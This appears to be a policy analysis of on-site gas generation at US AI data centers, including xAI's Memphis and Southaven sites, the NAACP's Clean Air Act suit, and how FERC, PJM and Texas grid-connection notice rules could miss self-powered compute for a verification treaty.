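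About 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached commercial operation, according to an estimate by Thomas quoted in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, about 35 GW of the 115 GW planned would reach operation. The rate may not apply to data centers, whose builders will pay more for power but also propose some sites they don't intend to build.

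Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, is the best-known example of a project announced without visible construction. Its developer, Fermi America, plans up to 17 GW of generation, almost a fifth of Cleanview's June total, including four nuclear reactors. Fermi bought used gas turbines from a factory in New Jersey and six new ones from another company's cancelled or changed project. It described the first stage of construction as complete on its website.

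In April 2026, Cleanview compared monthly satellite images of the site and found that Fermi had not started putting up any of the data center buildings and was making no visible progress. In June, Cleanview reported that the company still had no tenant and could not raise the money to build without one. An equipment purchase is therefore weaker evidence of a future data center than a signed customer.

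A project with no announced customer can gain one within months. In June, the developers of the 4.5 GW Homer City gas plant in Pennsylvania had turbines, pipeline deals and a construction contractor, but no announced customer. A few months later, Amazon filed plans for a 36-building campus that would use the plant's power, and satellite images showed that construction of the plant had started, according to Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers*. A treaty body that had dismissed Homer City as speculative would have had little time to correct the mistake, because the developers expect the first turbines to produce power in 2027.

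### What has happened since June

In June, Cleanview counted four sites, totaling 2 GW, that developers had built in the previous 18 months. It expected about 3 GW by the end of 2026. Its forecast for the end of 2027 ranged from 5 GW, if many projects ran late, to 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant stayed on schedule. Two large projects were already delayed. New Mexico had blocked a pipeline for a 2.45 GW OpenAI and Oracle site, and a supplier to Microsoft was struggling to get an air permit in New Jersey.

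The November figure of 4.9 GW is about 60% above the 2026 forecast and almost equal to the low figure for 2027. One of the new sites is Novva's plant in West Jordan, Utah, which Thomas says is among the largest operating in the country and started with almost no media attention.

Some of the apparent growth may come from a change in counting. On October 21, Thomas wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June. Four times the June figure of 1.1 GW is 4.4 GW, far below the 15.8 GW reported a month later. Cleanview may have revised the June figure when it launched the tracker, which records the status of each generating unit. The figures for operating capacity are more consistent. Thomas wrote that it had "nearly doubled", which implies almost 4 GW in October, so about 1 GW more would have had to start operating by late November. Reported capacity may also exceed what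 the plants can reliably supply, since BloombergNEF noted performance problems at Abilene and at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site.

### Who uses the power

Almost all of the capacity operating in June served developers of the most advanced AI models. xAI's two sites had 1,498 MW, or 75% of the 1,990 MW total. The Abilene campus, which serves OpenAI, had 360 MW, or 18%. The remaining 7% was at Vantage's site in Virginia.

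No similar breakdown is available for November. If xAI had added nothing and none of the new plants served a frontier developer, the share would be 38%. The true share is probably much higher, because Cleanview expected Meta's 400 MW in New Albany to be among the largest additions of 2026.

Frontier developers are also major buyers of future capacity. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases for data centers with more than 10 GW of on-site power. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, worth about $3.4 billion. The article relies on a Financial Times story with unnamed sources.

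The federal government has encouraged companies to supply their own power. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The signatories promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and to pay for the power lines and other equipment that deliver it. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) states that the purpose is to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills.

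McDermott's *White House's “BYOG” policy creates opportunities*, a law firm's note, describes the pledge as nonbinding and presents it as an opening for behind-the-meter projects. The pledge doesn't require companies to build on-site, since they could also keep it by paying for new plants that supply the grid. Many developers were already planning on-site power before the pledge. Of the capacity in Cleanview's June count, 92% dates from 2025 or later, and developers announced most of that in 2025.

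### Outside the United States

By BloombergNEF's November totals, 16 GW of planned capacity is outside the United States. EconoTimes calls the count global, but Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima*, a Czech account of the Guardian's coverage, says it covers the United States, the United Kingdom and mainland Europe. If Refresher is right, a low figure for the rest of the world may only mean that the count did not cover it.

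The British government has approved temporary fossil-fuel plants near data centers until the data centers can connect to the grid, according to Refresher. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage new gas plants, but BloombergNEF lists those rules among policies that require data centers to bring new generation onto the grid. Developers in Ireland must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. A notice rule triggered by grid connections would more easily cover an Irish data center built under these rules than an off-grid site in Texas.

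The published summaries give no separate figures for Canada, the Gulf states or China. S&P Global combines Canada with the rest of North America. Global Energy Monitor reports 24 GW of gas plants under construction in China, but its August summary does not show how much, if any, will serve data centers directly. These gaps are serious for an international agreement because a US total cannot show how much private power other parties have.

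### The possible blind spot

The 4.9 GW operating in November is a rough upper limit on the known US generation that a connection-based rule could miss today. Such a rule would actually miss less, because some of these sites have also applied for grid connections. At Shackelford, generating capacity is 1.5 to 1.84 times IT capacity. At those ratios, 4.9 GW of generation could support about 2.7 to 3.3 GW of computing equipment. That is enough for roughly 2 million to 3.3 million H100-equivalents at 1 to 1.3 kW each, and more with newer chips.

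Cleanview's range of 5 to 13 GW is still a reasonable guide for the end of 2027, though 5 GW now looks too low. The total would be 20.7 GW if builders finished everything that was under construction in November, but that is unlikely. Homer City's developers expect to finish in 2029, and Cleanview thinks the New Mexico project will probably run into 2028. If the 15.8 GW under construction includes both plants in full, leaving them out brings the total to just under 14 GW. A range of 5 to 14 GW of generators would support roughly 3 to 9 GW of computing equipment. By comparison, BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a single year.

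## What did public records show, and when, at xAI's Memphis and Southaven sites?

The two xAI sites that dominated Cleanview's June count of operating on-site power are near Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, trains its chatbot Grok there. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, and some recent reports call xAI "SpaceXAI."

The sites are unusually well documented because the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a US civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over the gas turbines at the second site. Most of the dates below come from three documents by its lawyers: the *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (February 2026), the *Complaint* (April 2026) and the *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (May 2026). These documents give one side's case, but much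 of the chronology for the second site rests on dated photographs and on emails from xAI and its consultant to a state regulator, so it is more reliable than the claims about pollution or illegality.

### Colossus 1, from 2024

CTC Property LLC, an xAI subsidiary, began leasing the Memphis site on March 22, 2024. The plan to build "the world's largest AI supercomputer" there became public through the Greater Memphis Chamber on June 5. By August, 16 gas turbines were powering the site, so the computers had probably started running by then.

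| Date | Event | MW | Record and holder | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2024 | xAI's subsidiary leases the site | – | Lease, held by the parties | Unclear |
| June 5, 2024 | xAI's plan becomes public | – | Announcement, Greater Memphis Chamber | Same day |
| By August 2024 | 16 turbines power the site | 105 | No permit application | Within a few months, when residents found out |
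| January 2025 | CTC applies to run 15 turbines | 195–248 (estimate) | Air-permit application, county health department | Unclear |
| By March 31, 2025 | xAI has installed 35 turbines | 421 | No permit | April 2025, in thermal images |
| July 2, 2025 | The county permits 15 turbines | 195–248 (estimate) | Air permit, county health department | July 2025 |
| By the end of summer 2025 | The grid and the permitted turbines share the supply | Not given | Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company | Unclear |

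In its notice letter, the NAACP said residents uncovered 35 turbines in 2024. According to its complaint, xAI didn't reach 35 until March 2025, so residents probably found fewer at first.

Anyone who estimated the site's size from the permit application would have come up with a figure that was too low. The application covered 15 turbines, which would total 195 to 248 MW if all were the SMT-130, a model that xAI's consultant has rated at both 13 MW and 16.5 MW. Two months later the site had 421 MW.

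Outsiders learned the rest from aerial surveys. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the NAACP, released thermal images that showed more than 30 turbines in use, according to Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. A flight on June 15 showed 26 turbines at the site, three of them new, despite claims that half were being removed. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reported that the site's total output had barely changed.

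Shelby County's health department issued the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (Asianet Newsable, 2025). The company removed the other 20. Wittenberg wrote in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (2026) that more than 30 turbines had powered the site for over a year by then. The complaint doesn't support that, since it lists only 16 in August 2024.

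The complaint gives no date for a grid request at Colossus 1, but the site was running on its own turbines about a year before the NAACP's papers first mention grid power there.

### Colossus 2, from 2025

xAI bought the property for its second data center, in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, in March 2025, and a local newspaper reported the purchase on March 7. On May 5 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an update on its dealings with the company. The two had discussed grid options for up to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not submitted a final request. At that point a notice rule that depended on a formal application would have had nothing to act on, even though the utility already knew roughly how large the site might become.

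In July, another xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC, separately bought land for the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI planned a permanent 1.2 GW plant there but wanted to run temporary turbines before it had a permit. On July 25 it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it believed the law allowed this. It described the machines only as "portable gas-fired combustion turbines", without giving their number, model or capacity.

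MDEQ answered four days later in a two-paragraph letter. It agreed that the turbines were exempt, on the understanding that each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would remain for less than 12 months, which made it "temporary". The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

| Date | Event | MW | Record and holder | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys the data center site in Memphis | – | Property sale; newspaper report | March 7, 2025 |
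| By May 5, 2025 | xAI and the utility discuss grid power | Up to 1,100 | Statement by the utility; no final request | May 5, 2025 |
| July 2025 | MZX Tech buys the plant site in Southaven | – | Deed in MZX Tech's name, land records | Once the deed was on record |
| July 25–29, 2025 | xAI describes its plan and MDEQ exempts the turbines | Not given | Email and letter, MDEQ | By February 2026, through records requests |
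| August 1, 2025 | The first three turbines arrive | 39–50 | Consultant's emails, MDEQ | By February 2026, through records requests |
| August 22, 2025 | MZX Tech applies for a permanent plant | 1,200 | Air-permit application, MDEQ | Draft permit on January 16, 2026 |
| September 10, 2025 | The consultant reports plans for 18 turbines | 400.5, later 354 | Emails, MDEQ | By February 2026, through records requests |
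| October 31, 2025 | At least 9 of 18 turbines are running | – | Aerial and thermal photographs, NAACP's lawyers | By February 2026, in the notice letter |
| December 18, 2025 | xAI's deadline for bringing the total to 27 | 495 | Consultant's email, MDEQ | By February 2026, through records requests |
| January 17, 2026 | Musk announces that the computer is operational | "First Gigawatt" cluster | Post on X | Same day |
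| March 10, 2026 | MDEQ permits 41 permanent turbines | 1,200 | Air permit, MDEQ | Same day, at a public hearing |

The emails to MDEQ were public records, but someone had to know the plant existed before asking for them. According to the NAACP's notice letter, neither xAI nor MDEQ had announced the temporary turbines. Floodlight reported that the only public hearing before the permit decision took place on February 17, 2026, more than six months after the first turbines arrived.

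The records conflict on some details. According to the NAACP's brief, all 18 turbines were on the site by the end of August, but on September 10 the consultant still described the eighteenth as yet to arrive. The brief dates the permit March 11, but Wittenberg reported it on March 10. The consultant gave two capacities for the same 18 turbines, first 400.5 MW and then 354 MW. The NAACP used the lower ratings to calculate a total of 495 MW for 27 turbines, which would be 566 MW at the higher ratings.

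Both figures are far below the gigawatt that Musk announced in January. The gap may have been wider at the time, because the consultant had told MDEQ that the nine newest turbines would not run until they had pollution controls, and some of that work was unfinished on January 8. Musk may have been counting planned capacity, or the site may have had another source of power. Anyone who treated his post as a measurement could have overestimated the computing at the site by a factor of two or more.

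The draft permit, published a day before Musk's post, described a future plant with entirely different turbines and did not cover the ones already running, so it would have misled readers in a different way.

### After the permit

xAI kept adding temporary turbines. The NAACP's complaint, filed on April 14, relied on a satellite image from April 7 and counted at least 27. An image taken on the day of filing showed 33. In June the number was 57, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives 59 for July. By October it was 69, as Mississippi Today reported.

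These later reports don't give megawatts, but Cleanview's June total of 1,498 MW for xAI's two sites allows a rough estimate of Southaven's capacity. Subtracting up to 248 MW for the permitted turbines at Colossus 1 leaves about 1,250 MW in Southaven. The 57 turbines there would produce about that much if the 30 that arrived after December averaged 25 MW each (495 + 30 × 25 = 1,245 MW). On this estimate, the temporary plant was about as large as the permanent plant it was meant to precede.

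### A plant in one state, a data center in another

The Southaven plant is about a mile from the Colossus 2 data center, across the state line in Mississippi, which regulates the plant's air pollution. The data center is in Shelby County, Tennessee, where the county health department had handled the permit for Colossus 1.

A notice rule that looked at one property at a time could miss the connection between xAI's data center in Memphis, which has no power plant on its land, and its power plant in Southaven, which has no computers. If the rule covered only data centers that generate power "on site", xAI could argue that neither property qualified.

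Ownership records would help only after some research, because MZX Tech owns the plant and holds its permit, and a search for xAI's name might not find it. The link is clearer in the correspondence, because Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, is also an authorised signatory for MZX Tech. Tom's Hardware has confused Memphis and Southaven, placing Colossus 2 in Southaven.

Musk announced a third data center, Colossus 3, on December 30, 2025. It is in Southaven, immediately south of Colossus 2 and about 0.8 miles from the plant, so the two neighbouring data centers are in different states. When the NAACP sued in April, xAI had not publicly explained how it would power the new building.

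Work at Southaven appears to have started around the beginning of 2026, but MDEQ again learned of it late, at a meeting in July, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The company was seeking permits to control polluted rainwater from construction when it "became apparent" that work had already begun. Inspectors confirmed this the next day. MDEQ sent two violation notices on August 10, and the company told investors on October 22 that the fines could reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that equals 244 days of violations, though the two notices may cover some of the same days.

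If a power plant and its data center were on opposite sides of a national border, each country could report only its half of the project, or leave the reporting to the other. The agreement would need to specify which country must give notice.

### Matching the pollution figures to the turbines

Press reports give very different totals for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, mostly because the number of turbines kept changing. All the figures below are for the site's potential to emit, not its measured emissions. Potential to emit is the most the site could release in a year under its design and any legal limits.

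| Turbines | MW | Nitrogen oxides, US tons a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 at Colossus 1 | 421 | Over 2,000 | SELC, June 2025 |
| 15 permitted at Colossus 1 | 195–248 (estimate) | 87 | Limit in the permit |
| 27 in Southaven | 495 | 1,733, often rounded to 1,700 | NAACP's brief |
| 33 in Southaven | Not given | 2,508 | NAACP's brief |
| Probably 69 in Southaven | Not given | Over 5,000 | NAACP, October 2026 |
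| 41 permanent turbines in Southaven | 1,200 | 423 | Limit in the permit |

Matching the 5,000-ton estimate to 69 turbines is an inference. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI* reported the estimate in October, when the count was 69, but didn't give the number of turbines it was based on. The NAACP could have calculated it when there were 57 or 59.

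Nitrogen oxide emissions are also a poor guide to a plant's generating capacity, and an estimate based on them alone could be off by a factor of ten. The 27 temporary turbines could release about 3.5 tons per megawatt each year. The permit for the permanent plant allows about 0.35 tons per megawatt, because its turbines must have better pollution controls.

### NAACP v. xAI

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in northern Mississippi. The plaintiffs allege that the companies built and ran the plant without a state construction permit or the stricter federal permit for a major source of pollution, and that they broke the rules for hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the turbines until xAI has the permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 they also asked for a preliminary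 injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues.

xAI asked the court on June 15 to dismiss the case. It argued that its turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that the Constitution doesn't allow private citizens to enforce the Clean Air Act in this way.

The federal government took xAI's side on the same day. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the US Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then end it. The department claimed that it alone could terminate a citizen suit of this kind, and that Mississippi had already decided the turbines needed no permit.

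It also called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the court that the US military had used a government version of Grok in attacks on Iran, according to Mississippi Today. He argued that the military would find it harder to keep pace with adversaries if xAI could not keep improving the model. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, said a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

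Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the Justice Department could join the case, but she found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the department dismiss a citizen suit on its own. She also wrote that the national security concerns were not relevant to the case, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. An appeals court had earlier refused to pause the proceedings.

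On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's own motion in a 28-page opinion. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality rules, and that the NAACP may sue. The opinion repeats the complaint's figures of 27 turbines, 495 MW and 1,700 tons, but The Vanguard USA (2026) points out that these remain allegations. The judge has not determined how much the turbines pollute or ruled that xAI must pay a penalty, and the request for an injunction was still pending in November.

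MDEQ has not changed its position. A spokesperson said in early November that the agency took the opinion seriously but was not a party to the case, so the order did not bind it. The agency promised to ensure its policies comply with the law once the litigation ends. It had already let xAI keep some of the turbines five months longer than the original 12 because the permanent ones were late.

The company now says it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). That would be almost two years after the first ones arrived.

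An international treaty would normally make the host government responsible for reporting its own data centers. In this case, the government argued that the data center was too important to national security for the lawsuit to continue. It did not ask to keep the site secret, but a government with such a strong interest in a data center may be slow to look for reasons to report it.

### How many months of warning?

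The lead times depend on when computing began, which is uncertain at both sites. For Colossus 1, the best available date is August 2024. For Colossus 2, according to the NAACP's brief, all 18 of the first turbines were powering the data center by November 2025, but Musk didn't announce that the computer was operational until January 17, 2026. The power used in November may have been for testing, and computing may have begun before Musk's announcement. The table therefore gives a range of lead times for Colossus 2, based on start dates from November 5, when the consultant reported the turbines running, to January 17.

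| Record | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lease or purchase of the data center site | 4–5 months before | 8–10 months before |
| First announcement or utility statement | 2–3 months before | 6–8 months before |
| Purchase of the separate plant site | – | 3–6 months before |
| Regulator's exemption letter | – | 3–6 months before for MDEQ; up to 1–3 months after for the public |
| Air-permit application | About 5 months after | 2–5 months before, for MDEQ |
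| Draft permit for public comment | – | Between 2 months after and 1 day before |
| Aerial and thermal images | About 8 months after | Up to 2–3 months before, for whoever took them |
| Final air permit | About 11 months after | 2–4 months after |

The land deals gave the earliest warning but included no capacity figure. The utility's statement was more useful because its 1.1 GW figure was close to the capacity the temporary plant reached a year later. But the utility was describing talks, and xAI could have dropped or moved the project without telling anyone.

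MDEQ knew in July 2025 that turbines were coming, and by September 10, two to four months before computing began, it had a figure of 400.5 MW. The public had to file a records request or fly over the site to find out about the turbines. A treaty body with access to MDEQ's files could have had the same warning as the agency.

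## How does a rule tied to grid connection requests miss these sites?

xAI's early talks with the Memphis utility would not have triggered a notice, because the company had not yet filed a final request. A connection-based rule can fail in four ways. The builder may never file a request. The rule may require notice only when the utility approves the connection or switches it on, by which time the computers are already running on other power. The request may state only the power that the site will take from the grid. Or the power plant's owner may do the filing, which leaves a record of a power plant but not of a data center.

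### A 300 MW data center under a 75 MW rule

A data center that needs 300 MW, including cooling, could run about 230,000 H100s, assuming 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.3. A hypothetical rule requires utilities to tell a national agency about every request to connect a load of 75 MW or more.

Suppose the builder commits to the project in month 0. The utility needs 24 months to approve a grid connection and 48 months to energize it, but a private power plant can be running by month 18. These assumed dates are in line with current US waits and delivery times.

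| Power supply | Load request | What the agency learns | When, relative to the start of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 300 MW in month 0 | A 300 MW data center is planned | 48 months before |
| Bridge power, early request | 300 MW in month 0 | A 300 MW data center is planned | 18 months before |
| Bridge power, late request | 300 MW in month 24 | A 300 MW data center wants a connection | 6 months after |
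| 60 MW from the grid, 240 MW on site | 60 MW in month 0 | Nothing | – |
| Co-location | None; the power plant's owner files | Nothing | – |
| Off-grid | None | Nothing | – |

The rule works well for the grid-only site. Even if the agency learned of it only when the utility approved the connection, it would have 24 months of warning.

With bridge power, the choice of trigger matters much more. If the builder files in month 0 but the rule requires notice only at approval, the agency hears six months after computing starts. If the rule requires it only at energization, the delay is 30 months. Lawmakers might prefer a late trigger because it would filter out projects that nobody will build. In Texas, for instance, approvals to energize cover only a small fraction of the requests. But a late trigger would also remove the advance warning about every site that starts on its own generators.

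The site with 240 MW of its own generation stays below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 50 MW would produce a notice, but the notice would describe a 60 MW data center, and an agency would estimate about 46,000 H100s from it instead of 230,000. That could be worse than no notice, because an agency with a plausible figure on file has little reason to investigate. The figure would also stay at 60 MW if the builder later doubled the on-site plant.

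Suppose the power station next to the co-located site produces 1,000 MW. Its owner asks to change the station's grid agreement so that 300 MW can go to the data center, and the grid operator then records the station as offering 700 MW to the network. The Susquehanna filing took this form. An agency that also read power plants' filings might learn of the data center well in advance, but the hypothetical rule covers only load requests.

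The agency does not learn about the off-grid site unless its owner later applies to connect to the grid. If the owner applied for 300 MW in month 36, the agency would learn of a data center that had already been running for 18 months. An application for 60 MW of backup supply would still not trigger a notice.

### FERC's rules on co-location

Real US rules have similar gaps because they were written to manage the grid. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) covers data centers beside power plants in the PJM region. It defines co-located load as demand "physically connected to the facilities of an existing or planned Customer Facility" on the plant's "side of the Point of Interconnection to the PJM Transmission System". A power plant with no connection to PJM's network has no such point, so a fully off-grid site falls outside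 the definition.

The definition also determines who files. PJM's rules define an "Interconnection Customer" as a company that asks "to interconnect a new generation facility" or to enlarge an existing one, so the power plant company files.

FERC added a requirement that could help trace the data center. PJM lawyer Stanisz (2026) explains in *Summary of FERC's December 18, 2025 Order on Co-Located Load* that the plant's owner must name an "Eligible Customer" that will take transmission service for the co-located load. But that customer may be a utility or a power marketer, so the form could show that a large load exists without naming the company that runs the computers.

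FERC has authority over the power plant's connection and over the transmission service that the data center uses. Stanisz notes that in the order, FERC declined to settle fully who has authority over connecting the data center itself. States regulate retail electricity sales and decide where power plants may go. FERC described the federal and state powers as overlapping, with no gap between them.

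PJM told FERC that there could be gaps in state regulation. As PJM understands Pennsylvania law, a company that sells electricity to a data center may not be regulated as a public utility. PJM also said that New Jersey had declined to regulate retail sales to large users. If PJM is right, an off-grid data center in either state might buy all its power from a private plant without creating any utility record. The builder would still need other approvals, but those would not come from the grid connection process.

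Talen, the owner of the Susquehanna station, argued in the same case that a data center with no grid connection receives no service for FERC to regulate. Talen wanted to limit FERC's authority over its own project, but FERC's definition leads to the same conclusion for an off-grid site.

Grid operators have a practical reason to track co-located data centers. Some arrangements rely on protective equipment to stop the data center from drawing grid power when its power plant fails. PJM warned that if this equipment also failed, a large data center would instantly draw a lot of power from the grid. An off-grid site can't do this, so a grid operator has much less reason to ask about it, even if it contains many chips.

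### The 50 MW netting limit

PJM has let customers with behind-the-meter generators subtract the power they produce from the demand used to calculate their transmission charges, a practice called netting. Under the old rules, the 300 MW data center in the example, with 240 MW of its own generation, could count as 60 MW. PJM told FERC that a data center supplied entirely by a neighbouring generator could avoid all of these charges "by netting to zero".

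Netting affected planning as well as bills. FERC found that PJM has to serve these customers but "does not consider such customers in transmission and resource adequacy planning". If a customer's generators failed, PJM could have to supply demand it had not planned for. A notice rule based on PJM's planning records would have missed the same demand.

In December 2025 FERC told PJM to set a limit, and PJM proposed 50 MW, based on the size of a site's generators. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) accepted the number but applied it to load instead. A customer may subtract up to 50 MW of load at one "electrical location", however large its generators are, and backup generators do not count. Some companies had asked for 200 MW, but FERC preferred 50 MW because PJM would then plan for more of the demand it might have to serve.

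In the example, the customer could subtract only 50 MW of its 240 MW of generation, so PJM would plan for 250 MW instead of 60 MW. That would greatly improve a notice rule that used PJM's figures. But the data center might still reserve only 60 MW, because FERC also opened new transmission services to customers with their own generators, if they can limit what they draw from the grid.

The site's total demand should appear elsewhere in PJM's accounts. According to Stanisz, PJM must charge co-located loads for two grid services based on gross demand, meaning demand before any subtraction. The services are regulation, which balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and black start. PJM would need a figure for the full 300 MW to calculate those charges, but if it relied on meter readings, it would have that figure only after the site started running.

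The limit could also encourage builders to divide their projects. EDF power solutions, an energy developer, warned FERC that companies might put several smaller loads close together to stay under the limit, and FERC acknowledged that it "could encourage the development of smaller loads combined with smaller generators". If a builder split the 300 MW campus into six 50 MW blocks and PJM accepted each as a separate electrical location, the whole campus could still net to zero.

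FERC gave customers that already use netting a three-year transition and exempted some with existing contracts, so the new limit would not immediately correct PJM's figures for sites that are already running.

### The six orders of June 2026

FERC issued its orders to the six regional grid operators on the day it accepted the netting limit. Its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak load of at least 50 MW, that "interconnects to the transmission system" at more than 69 kilovolts and "is not part of a co-location arrangement".

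An off-grid site fails the connection test because it doesn't connect to the grid. The final condition excludes co-located data centers, which FERC is handling separately for PJM. The definition could work better for a site that generates some of its own power, because "peak load" can be read as the site's whole demand. On that reading, a 300 MW data center that takes only 40 MW from the grid still counts as a large load if its connection meets the voltage test.

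The Department of Energy had proposed a 20 MW threshold, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). If the grid operators counted only power from the grid, the lower threshold would cover more data centers that use a small connection to supplement their own plants.

These orders do not cover some of the best-known self-powered sites, including the Abilene and Shackelford campuses in Texas and xAI's data centers in Memphis. The orders apply only to the six grid operators and their members, which Wilson and Li note serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Most of Texas has its own grid, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which serves Memphis, is not a member of any of the six.

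Even within the six regions, the authority Wilson and Li describe covers transmission service, the studies of requests for it, and the network upgrades needed to provide it. If a data center never requests transmission service, FERC has no request to study and no service or upgrades to price.

### What the grid operators proposed in November

The grid operators filed their proposals in November 2026. PJM's proposal is the most useful for finding data centers. It defines a large load as 50 MW or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA. PJM would use its Large Load Registry to set a baseline for each existing site and then study any increase.

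T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reports that PJM's registry will contain each site's location, supply of generating capacity and planned growth in demand. An agency that monitors AI data centers would want the same information. But PJM depends on utilities to report their customers, and an off-grid data center may not be any utility's customer.

PJM's plan to study large loads and new power plants together could make it easier to match a data center to the plant that will supply it, even if different companies file the two requests.

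Another part of the proposal may lead to smaller connection requests. Customers could connect sooner if they agreed to cut their grid use within five minutes when PJM told them to. The first failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service, according to Holland & Knight. A data center with its own generators could accept those terms more easily and could reserve less firm grid power.

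The New York grid operator's definition covers loads of 50 MW or more, including separate loads in close proximity. Holland & Knight explains that loads meet the proximity test if they are within two miles and two electrical buses (connection points on the network) of each other and in the same capacity region. That would make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up a campus. The proposal also includes a "zero-withdrawal" service, apparently for customers that connect to the network but take no power from it. A data center using that service could appear in the grid operator's records even if its own plant supplied all its electricity.

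The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, argues that its existing rules are enough. It already requires registration and forbids netting, so co-located loads pay for supporting grid services on the same basis as other loads. If its planners count demand the same way, they would include the example data center's full 300 MW. A companion filing would clarify when the operator must study co-located and behind-the-meter generation.

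California's grid operator would leave local utilities in charge of connections, so a national agency would have to collect notices from several companies. The proposals for New England and for MISO, the operator covering much of the Midwest and part of the South, deal largely with costs and supply. MISO has offered a public dashboard, and the New England proposal would require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply.

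The comment periods were still open at the start of December, so FERC may still change any of these terms. The proposals could improve records for data centers that connect to the grid, but they would not create a record for a data center that stays off the grid.

### Texas and NERC

Texas Senate Bill 6, which has a 75 MW threshold, applies to customers that request a new or expanded grid connection. An off-grid data center makes no such request, so it generally stays outside ERCOT's process.

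The law is more likely to cover sites that combine grid power with their own generators. It counts the total load at a single site, so a 300 MW data center that requests 60 MW from the grid might still exceed the threshold. The law's disclosure rule for large backup generators might also apply, because the site's own 240 MW of generators could supply 80% of its demand. But the builder might argue that generators running every day are not "backup".

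The Texas review of co-location deals at existing plants would reveal some data centers that never file their own load request, but it would miss a data center beside a new, isolated plant.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid and registers the companies that must follow them. Its legal authority covers users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, which is the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. NERC could register a large data center that uses this network, but not one that is fully off-grid.

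### Do builders apply for grid power anyway?

Most builders that start with their own generators probably want a grid connection eventually, because grid power is usually cheaper. They have to file a request to get one. If they file before computing starts, a rule triggered by the request still gives useful warning.

Builders also have good reasons to apply early, since an early application can secure an earlier place in the process and the fees are small compared with the value of the project. The draft Texas rule's fee of $50,000 per MW would come to $15 million for a 300 MW site. At SemiAnalysis' lower estimate of revenue from AI computing, such a site would take in that much in about two days.

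The published counts of on-site power plants don't test this argument directly. They show how many plants are planned, under construction or operating, but not how many of the data centers have filed grid requests. The four sites that Cleanview counted as operating in June 2026 allow only a rough check:

| Site | On-site power in June 2026 | Evidence of a grid connection or request |
|---|---|---|
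| Colossus 2 | About 1,250 MW (estimate) | Talks with the utility, but no final request by May 2025 |
| Abilene | 360 MW | Runs partly on grid power |
| Colossus 1 | Up to 248 MW (estimate) | Grid power about a year after computing started |
| Vantage, Virginia | About 130 MW | Had evidently approached the utility before the turbines arrived |

All four sites had a grid connection or had at least discussed one with a utility. That supports the argument, but discussing a connection is not the same as requesting one, and Colossus 2, which had about 63% of the total on-site capacity, has no known request. xAI may have filed one since May 2025 without announcing it, so the lack of a known request is weaker evidence than a confirmed refusal to file.

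The other three sites don't settle the question of timing, since the dates of any formal requests for Colossus 1 and Vantage's site are unknown. A request made after the computers start would support the argument but would give no advance notice.

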